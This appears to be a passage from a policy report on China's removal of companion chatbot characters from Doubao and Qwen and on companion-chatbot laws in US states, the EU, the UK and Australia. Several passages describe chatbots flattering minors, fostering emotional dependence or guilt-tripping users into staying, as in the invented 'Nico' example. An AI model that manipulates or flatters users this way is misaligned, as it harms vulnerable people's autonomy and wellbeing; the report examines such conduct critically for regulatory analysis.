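| End of humanlike and user-built agents | July 15 | July 10 |
| End of all other agents | July 15 | July 15 |
| Ways to save chats | Screenshots or exported text | Copying, screenshots or an "export dialogue" button |
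| Last date for saving chats with user-built agents | October 15 | Before removal on July 10 |
| Alternative offered | New characters in ByteDance's app Maoxiang | None |

Accounts give different dates for Qwen's removal of characters because Alibaba issued two notices. 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026) reports both. A reminder sent to users gave July 15 as the end date for the whole agent service, while a platform notice gave July 10 for humanlike and user-built agents. Users who saw only the reminder could easily have missed the earlier deadline. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) gives July 15 for the companion features of both Doubao and Qwen, but that date is correct only for Doubao.

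The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026) relays a complaint on the social network Weibo that there was no easy way to export chats, though both companies did provide a way. Qwen had a button for this in recent versions of its app, according to IT之家's *阿里千问：拟人化互动类智能体、用户自建智能体7月10日下线* (2026). Doubao's notice, reproduced in IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), recommended taking screenshots or using the app's option to share a conversation as text. The complaint was still fair for people with long histories. The Economic Observer's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026) describes users who had to back up tens of thousands of messages by hand. Even with a complete export, users could no longer talk to the character.

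The fate of Doubao's data after the deadline is also less certain than some reports suggest. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that ByteDance would permanently delete the data on October 15. Under the notice, users would be unable to view or restore the data in Doubao after that date, and ByteDance would handle it under the privacy policy. The notice gave no date for erasing ByteDance's own copy.

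Nobody has published how many agents the companies removed. Doubao had more than 8 million agents and 26 million monthly users in May 2024. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, but there is no later count of its agents. People had built tutors and work helpers as well as companions. Maynard, in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, explains that Chinese companies use the same word, 智能体, for these characters and for AI agents that carry out tasks. An English headline about the removals might therefore wrongly suggest that China was giving up on task-performing agents. The removals did go further than the Measures, because people also lost English tutors they had built in Doubao.

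### Why they removed what adults could still have

Neither company blamed the Measures. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao cited "product function adjustments". Qwen cited upgrades and maintenance. The timing suggests that these explanations are incomplete, since Doubao closed the feature on the day the Measures took effect. Shanghai's regulator had already briefed nearly 100 platforms on the new rules, and on June 26 it reported the removal of more than 14,000 agents that broke existing rules, including some for gambling or for creating fake nude images.

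A more convincing explanation is that the rules are hard to apply inside a general-purpose chatbot. A company that writes five characters can test each one, but Doubao's users had written millions and could turn a work helper into a confidant by talking to it differently. If ByteDance had checked all 8 million agents that existed in 2024 and been right 99% of the time, it would still have misjudged 80,000, and it would have had to keep checking as the conversations changed. Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) quotes Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, who linked the removals to the agents' long-term memory and character settings because these can produce sustained emotional interaction.

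The fines can hardly have worried ByteDance or Alibaba, but an order to stop a service might have. An assistant that shares an app with millions of characters is exposed to some of their legal risk, because an app store acts on the whole app rather than on single features. Lawyers interviewed by the Economic Observer said that one set of controls could not easily meet both the standard for tools and the standard for companions. They thought the safest option available was ByteDance's, which was to keep companionship in a separate app.

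The companies had little financial reason to accept this risk. The Economic Observer reports that once developers exclude people looking for pornography, at most about 30% of the remaining role-play and emotional-support users return the next day, and few want to pay. Voice and images cost far more to generate than text. One founder's overseas companion product had 100,000 monthly users, but subscriptions covered only its advertising, so the founder closed the business in 2025. These figures come from the wider industry and may not match Doubao's, but Inflection had faced the same problem with Pi. Liu Dingding, an industry commentator quoted by Ma and Zhang, saw the removals as a way to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects.

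The Measures probably determined when the companies acted, and weak revenue made the decision easy. The law alone did not make characters impossible, since ByteDance kept Maoxiang open and sent Doubao's users there. Smaller companion apps also stayed open, according to Just Security.

### The move to Maoxiang

Maoxiang is a dedicated companion app, and Doubao's notice described it as a place to create new characters. Later reports refer to a transfer, but the Economic Observer found that only some data could move to Maoxiang, and not the memory of past conversations. Users could still rebuild a character's system prompt. Sixth Tone reports that the two apps' servers are not connected, so users doubted that a transferred character would be the one they knew.

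One regulatory advantage of separating the apps is that Maoxiang can apply time reminders and a minor mode to everyone without interrupting someone who is using Doubao to edit a report. But separation may make dependence more likely for some users. A person who used Doubao for homework and sometimes talked to a character now has a separate app whose main feature is characters.

Maoxiang's protections for children also looked weaker than the Measures seem to require. Just Security reports that, under the app's July 15 privacy policy, Maoxiang "may" ask users to verify their age. The minor mode starts if users identify themselves as underage, or if they or a guardian switch it on. The mode is strict once it is on. Beijing Daily found that it left only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. China's real-name registration system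 should make age checks easier than in the United States, but a child can still register with an adult's phone or identity number.

### Grief, and the reasons for the rules

A 24-year-old postgraduate named Li told Sixth Tone that she had spent up to two years talking to Scaramouche, a character from the game *Genshin Impact*, at one stage for more than five hours a day. She felt he had pulled her out of self-doubt. She understood the commercial and regulatory reasons for removing him, but thought the abrupt closure ignored users' rights and their emotional investment. "The platform's decision effectively ended our relationship," she said. Other users had modelled agents on dead relatives.

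Another user, Chen, had built an agent from her ex-boyfriend's history and recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She came to see her use as an addiction that made her cling to the past, and began to value the agent more than her real memories of him. When Doubao closed the feature, she joined a group defending users' rights, moved the character's data to Maoxiang and paid another platform for a new version, but neither replacement felt the same to her. Her case supports both sides of the argument, because by her own account the attachment was harming her, but the agent's sudden removal also hurt her and did not make her want it any less.

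Reporters tend to look for people with strong reactions, so these accounts cannot show how many users grieved. But the reactions they describe closely resemble those that followed Replika's update and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that society does not recognise this kind of grief, and asked platforms to help users save and move their characters.

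Longer notice seems to have been possible, since the agencies published the final Measures 96 days before they took effect. Doubao gave its users 12 days' notice before the characters stopped answering, and Qwen gave 6. OpenAI had given 15 days' notice for the final retirement of GPT-4o. The Measures' articles on copying data and giving notice did not protect Qwen's users, because Alibaba removed their agents five days before those articles took effect.

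Regulators base their case on the harm that dependence can do before anybody reaches a crisis. The official purposes of the Measures include protecting citizens' rights and the public interest, and an official quoted in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) said they were also meant to promote the industry's healthy development. The Measures encourage humanlike services for older people, children's care and people with special needs. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), the legal scholar Chen Liang expects the rules to push companies away from maximising immersion and "stickiness" and towards healthier products with clear limits.

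Zhejiang Daily's *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026) supports the rules with two surveys. A hospital team in Wenzhou surveyed more than 40,000 schoolchildren and found that excessive use of AI disrupted normal life for about 13% of the adolescents. In the other survey, more than a fifth of students said they wanted to talk only to AI when something troubled them. Neither result shows that AI caused the children's difficulties, and neither concerns adults with custom agents. The surveys support the minor mode better than they support removing adults' companions, which was the companies' decision.

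The removals relieved some parents, according to Just Security. The Economic Observer interviewed a student about to start the last year of high school, who had been bullied and had talked to a custom character for more than 200 days. The student found comfort in these conversations that had been missing offline. The Measures bar minors from having a virtual partner or relative, but an older teenager could still legally talk to other kinds of character. Doubao's removal of characters ended those conversations too.

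### After October 15

When Doubao's deadline passed, users lost access to any chats they had not saved. It is unclear how many characters people rebuilt in Maoxiang, whether those users stayed, and whether ByteDance has erased the old data. Some of the demand may have moved elsewhere. Just Security warned that users could go to smaller apps that were slower to comply. Some Chinese developers are building companions for foreign markets. The Economic Observer found that many products in those markets have content that would be illegal in China.

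ByteDance has since given Doubao a personal agent, Xiaodou. According to ifanr's review, *豆包加入个人助理之战，未来每个 AI 都想更「懂你」* (November 26, 2026), it remembers users over the long term and can take the initiative in carrying out tasks for them. The reviewer expects such an assistant to become more useful as people tell it more about themselves, and harder to leave for the same reason. Because Xiaodou has a practical purpose, it would normally count as a work assistant, a category the rules exclude. If a user starts confiding in it every night, that exclusion may no longer apply, and ByteDance will face the classification question it avoided by removing the characters.

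## United States laws, 2025 to 2027: which chatbots count as companions

ByteDance removed the characters from Doubao, which avoided a difficult question about how to classify it under China's rules for services that provide sustained emotional interaction. That change would not be enough under the newest American laws, because a plain assistant can count as a companion even if it has no characters to choose from. California's rules apply to chatbots capable of sustaining a relationship, and from January 2027 New York's will apply to almost any chatbot that holds an open conversation.

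Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). California and New York each passed one law in 2025 and a much stricter one in 2026.

### Designed for a relationship or capable of one

New York's first law took effect on November 5, 2025. Its definition covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship", including a platonic one (New York State Senate, *Section 1700 Definitions*, 2025). A system must do this by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these criteria with "and", so a companion that never raises the user's feelings first might fall outside the law.

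New York's law excludes bots that businesses use solely for customer service or internal work. It also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general assistant could try to rely on this second exclusion. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* interprets the definition to include chatbots that merely act as companions. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the word "designed", and it is doubtful that the law covers ChatGPT.

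Whether a chatbot counts as a companion under New York law matters less than it might, because the duties are light. New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires them to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, though the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The state attorney general enforces the law, and Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

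California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, has no test of design or marketing. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The law has three exclusions:

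- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, productivity or technical assistance
- video game characters that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses

Lawmakers' papers describe a narrower category. A California Legislature analysis of SB 243 contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with platforms such as Replika that are "explicitly marketed as companion chatbots". The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026) also describes companions in terms of their marketing. A company could cite these papers in court, but the enacted text is the stronger guide. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it counts as a companion unless one of the exclusions applies.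 Most of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had sustained a relationship with a general-purpose chatbot, which is also good evidence that such chatbots are capable of sustaining one.

Under SB 243, an operator must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or encouraging sexual conduct. Operators must report annually on crisis referrals starting July 1, 2027. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

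Because the extra protections apply only when the company "knows" a user is a minor, a 14-year-old who registers as an adult receives none of them, and the company has little reason to find out the user's real age.

### Adam's Law: check every age or protect everyone

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064. In his veto message, reproduced in another California Legislature analysis, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but objected that it could effectively ban minors from using the technology. He promised to work on a replacement, which became SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. He signed it on September 10, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text.

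Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition and exclusions, and also exempts colleges that provide a chatbot only for education and employers that provide one only to their staff. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The law's main change is that an operator must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everybody, so it can no longer avoid the rules by not knowing its users' ages.

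An operator that chooses to determine users' ages does so differently in an app and on a website. Another California law requires operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account and to send apps an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law treats a developer that receives this signal as knowing the user's age range. Where there is no signal, as in a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. The attorney general's proposed regulations accept face estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement of their age. The app method may be less reliable, since a child using a parent's old tablet could be labelled an adult.

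An operator that chooses to protect everyone must treat an adult whose age it doesn't know as a child. By default, the chatbot could not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications. Use would be limited to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. The operator could lift these limits only after learning that the user was an adult. It would also have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest or claiming to have emotions. Ani could not work well under these rules, though a homework helper could, so in practice a company with a companion mode will probably have to check ages.

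An operator can also exclude minors altogether. It must then meet the age-checking requirement and publish how it does so, but it avoids most of the other duties. This makes excluding teenagers much easier than building something suitable for them, which is odd because the law grew out of Newsom's objection to a ban.

Operators that admit minors must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot and publish a child safety policy. If they find a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, they must notify a linked parent, unless that would endanger the child, or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. They must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, including:

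- claiming a special understanding of the child
- giving excessive praise
- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
- presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going

The rule on memory is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. An operator can give them persistent memory by default if it has effective controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures. The law gives limits on conversations with many turns as an example of such controls. Microsoft's cap on Bing chats addressed the same concern.

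Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over breaches of the main design duties, though emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Independent audits begin by January 1, 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

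SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors, but its replacements do not start until July 1. Read literally, the text seems to leave California with fewer companion rules for children in the first half of 2027 than in 2026, although the suicide protocol remains in force throughout.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The definition does not mention relationships, memory or social needs, so it covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as clearly as it covers Replika.

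The law prohibits twelve "unsafe" features for minors. Eight concern the chatbot's manner, and for each of these the table gives an invented reply that might break the rule.

| Prohibited feature | Reply that might break the rule |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is a human, living or feeling character, real or fictional | "I am Lady Macbeth, and I cannot sleep." |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "As your tutor, I'm proud of you." |
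| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | "I prefer your second draft." |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "What a brilliant question!" |
| Raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt | "Here's the recipe. Are you still feeling lonely?" |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | "You said on Monday that your parents were fighting." |
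| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | "I was awake all night thinking." |
| Simulating companionship in other ways, or deceiving minors, as the attorney general's rules specify | Depends on those rules |

The other four cover promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug use; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails; and producing sexually explicit material.

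An operator can offer these features to a user only after determining, by an approved method, that the user is not a minor. Until then it must treat the user as a possible minor, so the effect resembles the choice in Adam's Law. A user's own statement can show that they are a minor but not that they are an adult. Operators must offer more than one method of age assurance, and at least one must avoid government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. They must normally delete the information immediately after the check.

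The exemptions are narrow. A customer service bot or a tool for efficiency, research or technical help qualifies only if it cannot respond on other topics. A separate exemption covers systems that a business uses internally. A shop might build its bot on a general model and instruct it to discuss only orders. The bot would probably avoid other topics, but the exemption requires that it be unable to discuss them, and a determined customer can often get around such an instruction.

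Only the attorney general can bring cases under the enforcement section, and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The state can also seek the return of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it.

New York's prohibition applies to what a chatbot does "at any point" in an interaction, whereas liability under California's Adam's Law generally depends on whether the operator took reasonable measures to prevent the prohibited behavior. If 100 teenagers each received one forbidden reply, and each reply counted as a violation, New York could seek up to $2.5 million (100 × $25,000). California could seek up to $500,000 (100 × $5,000) for negligence, or nothing if the company's measures were reasonable. The difference matters for ChatGPT for Teens because OpenAI's own rules for the product already prohibit much of what is on New York's list, yet testers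 still received replies that broke those rules.

Some of New York's rules could also prevent good replies. If a girl mentions on Tuesday that she has been cutting herself, the chatbot may not use that information on Thursday, even to ask whether she is safe. Adam's Law makes an exception to its memory limits for information needed to protect a child, but New York's text has no such exception. New York's provision restricts the use of this information but not its storage, although LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health.

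### One example under four laws

The table shows whether each law would cover four hypothetical products: a general chatbot that remembers users, talks about anything and sometimes asks how they are feeling; a version of that chatbot with a character mode like Grok's; a shop's service bot that will write a poem if a customer asks; and a software firm's coding assistant that also answers general questions. SB 243 and Adam's Law share a column because they share a definition.

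| | New York's first law | SB 243 and Adam's Law | S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Same chatbot with a character mode | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Shop's service bot | No | Doubtful, probably not | Yes |
| Coding assistant | No | Doubtful | Yes |

The character mode matters most under New York's first law, because it is good evidence that the company designed the product to simulate a relationship. Even with the mode, that law only probably covers the assistant, because the mode must have all three listed features and the company could argue that it markets the product as a whole for work. The later laws would cover the assistant even without the mode, but removing it would make compliance easier because the company would have fewer romantic and emotional replies to suppress.

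Under California's definition, the two doubtful results for the work tools both depend on the phrase "used only". If customers tell the shop's bot about their divorces, it arguably has a second use. To count as a companion, it would still need to be capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship, which is unlikely if it forgets each customer when the chat ends. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that the definition might catch website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes. A coding assistant with long memory and a friendly manner is a closer case than the shop's bot.

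S9051B covers both tools because neither is limited to its subject. Being covered does not make them illegal or automatically require age checks. A shop can avoid the checks by making sure its bot has none of the twelve features, but the bot would have to avoid complimenting customers on their orders, even with "Great choice!", because that might count as flattery.

### The other ten states

Hawaii's law is already in force. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues find that most of the twelve states limit their laws to chatbots with humanlike features that sustain relationships. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording that covers bots that simulate human conversation, so their laws apply to general assistants, as New York's second law does. Every state except Hawaii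 exempts business bots or other narrow uses.

All twelve states require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. When Tobey and colleagues published their comparison, ten had extra rules for minors. The exceptions were Rhode Island and New York, which signed S9051B eight weeks later. The extra rules generally call for parental controls and reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for prolonged use.

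In most of these states, the extra duties apply only once a provider knows, or should know, that a user is a minor. Colorado also requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires them where they are proportionate to the risk of sexual content. Connecticut prohibits offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of specified harmful interactions, so a company could break the rule even if no child has received a harmful reply. Washington goes furthest on disclosure, requiring providers to prevent a bot from claiming to users of any age that it is human.

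More laws may follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during the year.

### Congress and the question of override

The main federal bill on companions is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to verify users' ages, according to Medill (2026). A general assistant could therefore fall outside the ban but still have to verify every user's age. The bill would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or others, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office.

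The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, shows that the bill was added to the Senate's calendar on May 11 but had not had a floor vote. It appears to have still been awaiting one in December.

Other bills take a milder approach. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that on August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee backed a package that would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use. The House passed its own children's safety package in June, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

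Congress could also override the state laws. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December 4 no such override had become law. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that none of the three main frontier AI proposals then in Congress would override stronger state laws. President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but New York's law was still due to take effect on January 1.

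### Speech, privacy and the loss of support

Critics object that these laws restrict speech. Civil liberties groups call the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. S9051B seems more open to this objection than Adam's Law, because it prohibits opinions and fictional characters as well as sexual or dangerous content. Under S9051B, a 16-year-old studying *Macbeth* could not ask a chatbot to answer as Lady Macbeth. The statute calls its prohibitions "design features", but it defines most of them by the words a chatbot produces, so the label does not settle the objection.

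Vague terms make this worse because a cautious company will also suppress harmless replies. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The attorney general can clarify some of the terms through rules.

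In her 2025 order in *Garcia*, Judge Conway was reluctant to treat Character.AI's output as speech, which helps the laws' supporters. But she was deciding whether a family's lawsuit could continue, so the order bears only indirectly on whether a state may prohibit particular kinds of reply. She also distinguished defects in an app from the ideas it expresses, and a judge who applied that distinction could accept New York's limits on memory and still reject its ban on opinions.

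The privacy objection concerns adults as much as children, because a company has to check adults' ages to find the minors. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective measures, such as age verification and blanket bans, from social media regulation. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. New York's rules on deletion and alternatives to ID partly answer the privacy objection, but they don't help an adult who wants a companion without having to prove their age.

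Parental controls have critics too. On behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) opposes another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

Ambrose also warns against cutting children off from tools that help them, and some teenagers who lost access to companion apps said this had happened to them. Adam's Law partly addresses this concern. It allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and it prohibits encouraging emotional reliance but not offering comfort. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to regulating a chatbot's manner without restricting access, though its participants were adults. It gives little support to the limits on memory, since memory hardly affected attachment.

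Supporters reply that the danger is too serious to leave to the companies. When the New York Assembly passed the bill unanimously, its sponsor there, Alex Bores, cited the death of Adam Raine, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That case concerns ChatGPT, which explains why the sponsors did not want a definition limited to products sold as companions. It does not show that all twelve prohibitions are necessary, and no court has yet ruled on what caused his death. Common Sense Media, whose tests supply much of the evidence about chatbots' failures with teenagers, also campaigned for the bill. Its *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) states that the bill's sponsors wrote it with the attorney general, who will enforce it.

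Businesses have concentrated on changing the bills' wording. A coalition led by California's chamber of commerce called an early version of Adam's Law "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless lawmakers amended it (CalChamber, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have sought exemptions for some of their key products. An exemption for general assistants would exclude much of the companion use these laws are meant to address.

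## Rules in Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia have no law written only for companion chatbots. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, noted in May that companions may fall under the EU's laws on AI, online platforms and personal data. The United Kingdom and Australia rely mainly on online safety law.

To see how the rules differ, suppose a general-purpose assistant adds Nico, a romantic character for adults. Nico writes erotic text, remembers what users confide, sells outfits for its avatar and messages users after a day of silence. The company wrote the character itself and checks ages only by asking for a date of birth.

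| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | In force since 2018 | How a company uses personal data |
| AI Act (EU) | Manipulation ban since February 2025; disclosure duty since August 2026 | Harmful manipulation, and whether users know they are talking to AI |
| KIDS Act (EU) | Proposed September 17, 2026 | Minors' safety, including emotional dependence |
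| Digital Fairness Act (EU) | Proposed November 11, 2026 | Manipulative design and selling |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Covers some chatbots; consultation on the others open until January 26, 2027 | Illegal content, and content harmful to children |
| Age-restricted material codes (Australia) | In force for companion chatbots since March 2026 | Minors' access to sexual and other harmful material |

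### Italy's fine on Replika's developer

On April 10, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante had issued an emergency order against Replika two years earlier.

The European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision gives three grounds. When the Garante intervened in February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing its users' data. Its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects. It also had no way to check users' ages, at registration or later, although it said minors could not use the service. Luka had since added an age check, but the Garante found it deficient. The Garante ordered Luka to comply and opened a separate investigation into the data behind Replika's language model.

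None of these grounds concerns how attached people had become to Replika, so a company could comply on all three and still offer a character that encourages dependence. The British regulator's case against Snap did not address attachment either.

For Nico, the company would need a legal basis for each use of the conversations, such as producing replies, storing memories and training new models. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about a person's sex life, which users of a romantic character are likely to reveal, so the company would probably need users' explicit consent to process it. Relying on a stated date of birth to check age would also be risky, because the Garante had objected to weak age checks as well as missing ones.

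### What the AI Act's ban requires someone to prove

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the problem of attachment, because it bans some forms of manipulation. Under Article 5, a regulator would have to establish four things about Nico:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones
- these techniques materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, or have that as their objective
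- the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- the result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

Suppose Nico answers "goodnight" with "If you go now, I'll know you never loved me", and the user stays for another two hours. A system prompt telling the character to make users feel guilty would be good evidence of a manipulative technique. The instructions that reporters found in Grok's source code show that such evidence can exist. If the guilt-tripping came instead from training on users' approval, the company could argue that nobody had used the technique "purposefully".

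Significant harm would be harder to prove. Kirk and colleagues found that a friendlier manner increased users' attachment over four weeks but had almost no average effect on their emotional health. That result would help the company defend ordinary use over a month, but would help much less against a case about a particular user who had stopped sleeping or tried to harm themselves, because Article 5 does not require harm to the average user.

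Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. The regulator must still show distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. Loneliness is not on the list, so it would count only if a regulator could connect it to one of the listed vulnerabilities.

Violating either ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble". A large fine does little to address that criticism if violations are so hard to prove.

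The disclosure duty in Article 50 is much easier to enforce. A provider must design a chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time of their first interaction, unless this is obvious. The duty protects people who might otherwise take Nico for a person, but it does little for those who are attached to Nico despite knowing it is software. Unlike some American laws, the Act does not require reminders every three hours. A chatbot that says "I'm an AI, and I missed you all day" meets the duty while still claiming to have feelings.

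### The KIDS Act and the argument over minimum ages

The European Commission's new proposal, the KIDS Act, addresses emotional dependence directly, but only for minors. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 would cover AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The AI Act requires a regulator to prove significant harm, but the KIDS Act would not.

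Article 14 could still apply to Nico if the company labelled it an adult feature. If a 15-year-old could open the character by entering a false birth date, it would be accessible to minors. The same duties would apply to the assistant itself if it admitted teenagers, even after the company had removed Nico. Roeingh points out that the proposal's two categories therefore have little legal significance. A European provider would gain little by arguing that its product was only a general chatbot, whereas California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship.

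By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. New York's new law has no such exception. Providers would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though the smallest firms would be exempt from monitoring.

Roeingh sees two problems with the rule on dependence. Providers would have to predict before release an effect that may appear only after months of conversations that seem harmless. They could borrow measures from Kirk and colleagues, such as sadness at parting, but testing for dependence in children could cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address training, which is where much of a model's warmth comes from. This may matter less than it seems, because the proposal covers "system behaviors" as well as design features, and a reply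 that fosters dependence is a behaviour even if it results from training.

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). Her description is stronger than the text of Article 14, which does not ban friendliness or comfort. Providers would have to judge when either becomes likely to cause dependence.

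The European Parliament had asked for a higher age limit than the Commission proposed. Its non-binding resolution of November 26, 2025 called for a minimum age of 16 across the EU for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree (European Parliament, 2025). MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026) summarises a later expert report for the Commission, which recommended that children under 13 have no unsupervised access to such services, including companions.

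The Commission's proposal is stricter for social media than for chatbots, as *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) explains. Children under 13 generally could not have social media accounts, those aged 13 and 14 could have limited accounts under a parent's supervision, and older teenagers could open their own. Children under 13 could still use chatbots and companions if a parent enabled and controlled their access.

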